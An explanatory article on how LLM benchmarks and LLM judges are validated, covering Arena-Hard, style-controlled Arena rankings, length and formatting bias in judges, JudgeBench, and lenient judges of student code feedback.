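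A benchmark can rank models in roughly the right order without showing that any particular model is better than the next. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Arena-Hard-Auto, which is meant to solve this with harder questions. The researchers grouped about 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena by topic. A language model then scored the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The researchers drew 500 prompts from the topics with the highest scores.

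The judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer from an early version of GPT-4. It evaluates every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Each verdict also records whether the preference is strong or slight. Repeatedly resampling the verdicts and recomputing the scores gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's score.

Two further measures evaluate the benchmark itself. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Confidence agreement compares the benchmark with Arena by averaging a score over all model pairs. A pair scores +1 if both separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them. The second measure is needed because a benchmark that ranked models only by answer length could also have high separability.

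A benchmark's ranking can correlate highly with human votes even when the benchmark separates few pairs of models. Across 20 top models, MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.899 with Arena, but its separability was only 22.6%, or 43 of the 190 possible pairs. Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, or 166 pairs. A rank correlation ignores the size of a lead, so a model that averages 8.9 out of 10 ranks above one that averages 8.8, even if a different set of 80 questions could easily have reversed them. Such small differences may match Arena's order often enough to produce a high correlation, but they are poor evidence for choosing between two particular models.

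Li and colleagues report two correlations between Arena-Hard's ranking and Arena's. The 93.2% figure uses Arena's ranking for English prompts. The better-known 98.6% uses Arena's ranking for hard prompts only, with both rankings adjusted for style. The second comparison is fairer if the goal is to measure substance on hard questions, but it does not mean that Arena-Hard reproduces the ordinary Arena ranking with 98.6% accuracy. Arena-Hard's prompts also come from Arena, so neither figure shows how well it would rank models for other uses, such as legal work.

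Narrow confidence intervals do not show that a judge is measuring the right thing. Resampling Arena-Hard's prompts measures the error from having only 500 of them, but not a bias that affects every verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined how Arena-Hard's judges use their scoring criteria. With DeepSeek-R1-32B as the judge, the scores on individual criteria explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts. The scores for most criteria also had correlations above 0.93 with one another, so separate scores added little information. This could partly reflect real quality, since a good answer is often good in several ways, but a judge whose criteria do not explain its verdicts is difficult to check. The paper also argues that turning the verdicts into a single rating hides much of the uncertainty about the ranking.

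### A correlation depends on the models compared

Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena was 0.98 over the 38 models in its own paper and 0.92 over the 20 top models that Li and colleagues used. A high correlation is easier to reach when the models vary widely in quality. Suppose a benchmark sorts 40 models correctly into four tiers of ten, then orders the models within each tier at random. Its expected Spearman correlation with the true ranking is about 0.94, even though it is useless for choosing between models in the same tier.

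A third study, *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024), reports a correlation of only 0.30 between the same benchmark and Arena. It compared them on ten models, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. That range is wide enough that 0.30 would be a very poor result.

The figure is probably wrong, because the study's correlations do not fit its other results. The study gives Arena-Hard a correlation of 0.187 and a confidence agreement of 75.5%. Ten models form 45 pairs, so Arena-Hard must have put at least 34 pairs in the same order as Arena and reversed at most 11. The Spearman correlation then cannot be lower than 0.33. The 0.30 for AlpacaEval is possible, but only if nearly all the pairs that AlpacaEval could not separate were in the wrong order. The study's agreement figures seem more useful: 64% for length-controlled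 AlpacaEval, 76% for Arena-Hard and 84% for the researchers' own benchmark.

### Style control for human votes

All these correlations treat Arena's ranking as the standard, but its voters respond to style too. The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts that

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

The strengths are the values that best fit all the votes. Leaderboards usually display them on the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

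In August 2024, the site's operators added style terms to this formula, as they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The coefficients γ estimate how much each difference affects the vote. The method resembles length-controlled AlpacaEval, but it divides the length difference by the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

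Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. For two equally strong models, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. The effect was large enough to change the ranking:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
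|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Style control can remove part of a real difference in quality. For example, a longer answer to a math question may be better because it includes the reasoning, but the regression would count part of that advantage as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomized experiments to resolve it.

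Voters on another platform also preferred longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that asks users to compare two answers during an ordinary chat. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also favored answers that loaded more slowly, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought.

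Arena's *Sentiment Control* also adjusted the ranking for emoji counts and for each answer's tone, as labeled by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena still changes its method as it finds new biases. In August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term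 to the regression for each bias. Human voters can therefore show position bias, as LLM judges do, and one kind of correction works for both.

### Llama 4 and tuning to Arena

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure, and developers have a strong incentive to find other features that win votes. In April 2025, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch reports in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* that users noticed the version Meta released publicly lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers.

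Meta had labeled the Arena version experimental, but Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed their rules. The votes may have been sincere, but they were for a different model from the one people could download.

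*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test several private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates results even without any tuning, because every score contains some random error. If 27 versions were equally good and received independent votes, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

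The paper also found that access to Arena's data was very unequal. It estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how much this data could help, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also criticized Arena for retiring many models without telling their developers, which can make the ranking less reliable.

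Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was already public and that such testing helps developers find the version people like best. It also objected that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge picks the winner, rather than human votes. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as a gain on Arena itself. The result still matters to anyone using an LLM judge, because it shows that training on similar prompts can more than double a judge-scored win rate.

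Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough new votes. New votes should reduce the advantage from picking the version with the luckiest score, since that luck does not carry over, but they do not remove any advantage from training a model to please Arena's voters.

### Length and style bias in newer judges

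Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether length bias is still a problem. Norman and colleagues found almost none in the 21 judges they tested, all using the same prompt for comparing pairs of answers. For every judge, the Pearson correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no linear relationship.

Soumik (2026), in a separate paper that is also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs written to isolate one bias at a time. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 50, the two answers had the same content, but one used Markdown formatting, such as headers and lists, and the other was plain prose. The correct verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer,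 minus the share on which it preferred the other. All five judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so the results can go side by side:

| Judge | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) | Preference for length (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
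| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

The same judges look unbiased on one test and strongly biased on the other, so the difference must come mainly from the tests. Soumik's pairs keep the content nearly constant, so even a mild preference for length decides the verdict. In real MT-Bench answers, length varies along with quality, and the differences in quality usually matter more.

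That does not fully explain correlations so close to zero. Strong models often write fuller answers than weak ones, so even an unbiased judge would probably show some correlation with length on MT-Bench. The low figures could result from how the calculation combines the two answer orders. If it swapped the answers without reversing the sign of their length difference, a judge that consistently chose the longer answer would produce opposite verdicts for the same recorded difference, and the correlation would cancel out. Until someone rules this out, the low figures are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

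Soumik's results are more direct but come from small samples. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50. Style was the largest bias for four of the five judges, while Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger than its style bias. On 25 further pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they were not choosing on length alone.

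Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. Two people judged 30 of the style pairs for comparison and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. This suggests that most of the model judges overvalue formatting, though two people and 30 pairs is a small sample.

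Raju and colleagues saw such preferences while building their benchmark. Their judge, GPT-4o, tended to favor programming answers with detailed explanations even when the code was worse. When a prompt asked for a reply in Hungarian, it sometimes preferred a detailed English answer with bullet points to a short one in Hungarian. They changed the judge's instructions to put correctness ahead of style and to penalize replies in the wrong language. Unlike a regression on length, such instructions can address a specific mistake, but someone first has to notice the mistake by reading the judge's verdicts.

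## Checking a judge on hard and factual questions, where human raters also miss errors

For open-ended requests such as a travel blog post, people's preferences are the standard, so it makes sense to score an LLM judge by how often it agrees with human raters. But the answer to a math problem is right or wrong whatever the raters think, so a judge that reproduced their votes perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. A judge needs testing on answers already known to be right or wrong before it is used for factual, mathematical or programming work.

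### How a wrong answer misleads a judge

Zheng and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by having GPT-4 judge answers to ten math questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That number fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, and to 3 when they instead showed it a solution it had written in a separate prompt.

GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when given only the question. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One model answered $115 and the other $295. As the judge, GPT-4 worked out the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct. When the researchers gave it the question without the two answers, it got $280.

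The likely reason is that a language model predicts each word from all the text before it. Once the prompt contains "$295", the model is more likely to write that number when it reaches the total. Telling the judge to reason first leaves the wrong answer in the prompt, and in many cases GPT-4's working repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. Having the judge write its solution in a separate prompt avoids this, but only if the judge can solve the problem. With ten questions, the gap between 6 failures and 3 could also easily be due to chance.

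### How high agreement can hide a wrong score

A judge can give a model the wrong score even with the correct answer in the prompt. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested this on 400 trivia questions in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*. Nine models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered the questions. Eleven language models and two text-matching rules then marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of reference answers. Human raters found the task easy, and individual raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

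Most of the judges agreed with people at high rates, which made the judges hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore also used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does. Llama 3 8B agreed with people more than 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. The three best judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) reached 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people.

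A model's score here is the share of its answers marked correct, so a judge's wrong acceptances offset its wrong rejections. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 40 of 400 answers. If it wrongly accepts 20 and wrongly rejects 20, the score is exactly right. If it wrongly accepts all 40, the score is 10 percentage points too high.

Thakur and colleagues write that judges that agree with human raters over 90% of the time may still give scores more than 10 points away from the human scores. This is impossible on a single set of answers, because the score can't be off by more than the percentage of answers on which the judge and the humans disagree. It could be true if the 90% is an average over several models and the error is for one of them. Even the three best judges gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores.

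Many of the judges' errors involved incomplete answers. In a sample of answers from a small Llama model, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of incomplete ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" in place of "Edward VI". Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question.

Ranking the nine models was much easier than grading individual answers. A rule that only searched each answer for the reference text had a pi of 0.64, but its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about as high as GPT-4 Turbo's. The models varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank.

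### JudgeBench

Without a reference answer, the judge has to find the error itself. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test this, using hard questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, the judge gets little help from differences in style. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), math (56) and programming (42).

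The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest effort setting and 80.9% at its highest.

GPT-4o did better than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as only slightly better than random guessing. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

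Choosing between two answers was about as hard as solving the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. In programming, it solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the working program in only 64.3% of pairs. There were only 42 programming pairs, but all four models in this comparison were worse at judging programs than at writing them, while in math all four were better at judging answers than at solving the problems.

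The 2026 scores are much higher. Norman and colleagues ran JudgeBench on the same 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench:

| Judge | JudgeBench agreement with the correct answer | JudgeBench kappa | MT-Bench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.51 |
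| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o's apparent rise from 57% to 67% probably comes from a change in scoring. The original rule marked a pair wrong if the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues used one verdict per pair, so a judge gets half credit on average for such a pair, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.6% in the 2026 study and changed its verdict on 38.0% of pairs. Subtracting half of those leaves 48.6%, close to its original score of 50.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on only 2.2% of pairs, so the original rule would lower its score by about one point.

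The two scores of about 96% may also be slightly too high because they may leave out pairs on which the judge named no winner. With chance agreement at 50%, Gemini's 96.4% should give a kappa of 0.93, but the reported value is 0.84. If those pairs were left out, Gemini was right on about 92% of all pairs and Opus on about 94%. Both are still far better than any judge in the original study, even though the two models' built-in reasoning was turned off or limited.

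These scores don't show that the newer judges can catch their own mistakes. The wrong answers in JudgeBench came from GPT-4o in 2024. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A similar set built from a 2026 model's answers might be just as hard for that model.

### Human preferences as a yardstick

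Across three generations of OpenAI models, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 to 0.61, while on MT-Bench it stayed near 0.45. Agreement with MT-Bench's human votes gives almost no reason to prefer GPT-5.4 to GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by that measure but twentieth on JudgeBench.

This doesn't prove that the MT-Bench raters made mistakes. Many of the questions are matters of taste, and the answers come from 2023 models, whose errors may be obvious enough for all of these judges to catch. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard questions, crowd workers under time pressure may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer. That fits Arena voters' preference for longer answers, but Tan and colleagues didn't measure how often people choose the wrong answer on JudgeBench.

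If raters make such mistakes, the judge that agrees with them most often may not be the most accurate. Suppose raters pick the wrong answer in 10% of pairs. A judge that is always right will agree with them 90% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with them 82% of the time if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, but 100% of the time if it makes exactly the same mistakes.

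### Judges that approve too much

JudgeBench cannot show whether a judge is too lenient, because the judge must pick the better of two answers. In many applications, the judge must decide whether a single answer is acceptable. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2025) studied this kind of judging with 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, then judged whether each comment in one another's feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of the comments invalid.

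Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because so few comments were invalid, overall accuracy hides this. The last column below shows the accuracy each method would have if exactly 7.5% of comments were invalid:

| Method | Valid comments approved | Invalid comments rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |
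| Judge at the 96% and 25% marks | 96% | 25% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| Reject if 4 of 14 judges object | 95.5% | 30.9% | 90.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more errors than any other single judge but has the lowest accuracy in the table, because it also rejected about one in six valid comments. Kappa is a better sign of a weak judge than accuracy is. It is 0 for a judge that approves everything and only about 0.24 for the judge in the second row.

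A majority vote of all fourteen judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 30.9%. All fourteen judges missed the same 26% or 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures), so no voting rule could have caught them all. The newest of these judges came out in April 2025, so current models may do better.

A lenient judge can still help to estimate how good a model is, if its error rates are known. Let g be the true share of valid comments, c the share of valid comments that the judge approves, and e the share of invalid comments that it rejects. The judge's overall approval rate is

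P = g × c + (1 − g) × (1 − e)

and solving for g gives

g = (P − (1 − e)) / (c + e − 1)

If c is 0.96, e is 0.25 and the judge approves 94.4% of comments, the true share is about 92%. But the formula divides by only 0.21, so a one-point error in the approval rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimate.

Jain and colleagues made the estimate more stable by fitting this equation to all fourteen judges at once, using the human labels as fixed points. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average. They call this twice as good as the best vote, whose largest error was 2.8 points, but they seem to be comparing an average error with a worst case. The method also corrects only the total, so it cannot show a student which comment is wrong.

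### Ranking models by accuracy

A fallible judge may be enough if the aim is only to find out which model is more accurate. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers. They showed a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, pairs of answers without the solution and asked it to choose the one it was more confident was correct. They turned its choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does with human votes.

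On four benchmarks, the judge's ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the accuracy ranking. The researchers had removed models within one percentage point of each other, which makes the task easier, although they report that this had little effect.

The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which the judge, gpt-oss-20b, answered only 4.9% correctly. Its comparisons put 11 of the 55 pairs of models (20%) in the wrong order. The paper's headline claim of a Spearman correlation above 0.9 on all five benchmarks cannot be right for SimpleQA, since 11 reversed pairs among 11 models allow at most about 0.85. Still, comparing answers worked better than having the same judge mark each one correct or incorrect, which reversed 38% of the pairs. With o3 as the judge, which answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, marking answers individually worked slightly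 better.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, yet the judge still tended to favor the more accurate model, partly because weaker models often continued past their final answer and repeated themselves. When the researchers added such repetition to one of two answers that were both correct or both incorrect, the share of comparisons in which o3 chose that answer fell from 65% to 29%. The effect mostly disappeared when only one answer was correct.

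The ranking therefore depends partly on repetition, which is correlated with low accuracy. A developer could remove the repetition and raise a model's rank without getting any more answers right, and Remeli and Hardt did not test for this manipulation. Their method also ranks models only against one another, so the top model may still get most of the questions wrong.

Judges that agree on how to rank models may still disagree about individual answers. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, used three leading models as judges to score 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had an average Pearson correlation of 0.72, and they agreed least about the best answers.

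### Choosing a check

A program that can check the answer, for instance by running code against tests, is usually better than any judge, but it can be too strict about format. Tan and colleagues found that their program had marked some correct solutions wrong for this reason, so they had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too and dropped those on which the two disagreed. A sample of the failures is worth reading before anyone trusts the score.

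A reference answer is the next best option when people can phrase the same fact in many ways. The prompt should specify how complete an answer must be, since incomplete answers were the hardest to grade for the judges Thakur and colleagues tested. If there is no reference but the judge can probably solve the problem, it can write its own reference solution in response to a separate prompt that leaves out the answers under review.

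Feedback to a student can be valid in many different ways, so there is no single solution to compare it against, and an expert has to judge it. Jain and colleagues spent about 200 hours labeling feedback from five models, or roughly two and a half minutes per comment. Most labeling time goes into confirming valid comments. If 7.5% of comments are invalid, finding 50 invalid ones means labeling about 670. Adding known errors to the sample takes less labeling, though they may be easier to spot than natural ones. Either way, studies should report the share of errors the judge catches separately from the share of correct answers it approves.

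When experts can label only a small sample, a stronger judge can grade the rest. Its score on questions with known answers in the same field is a better guide to its ability than its agreement with human preferences. The test should include wrong answers from the models the judge will grade, and the judge should preferably not be one of those models.
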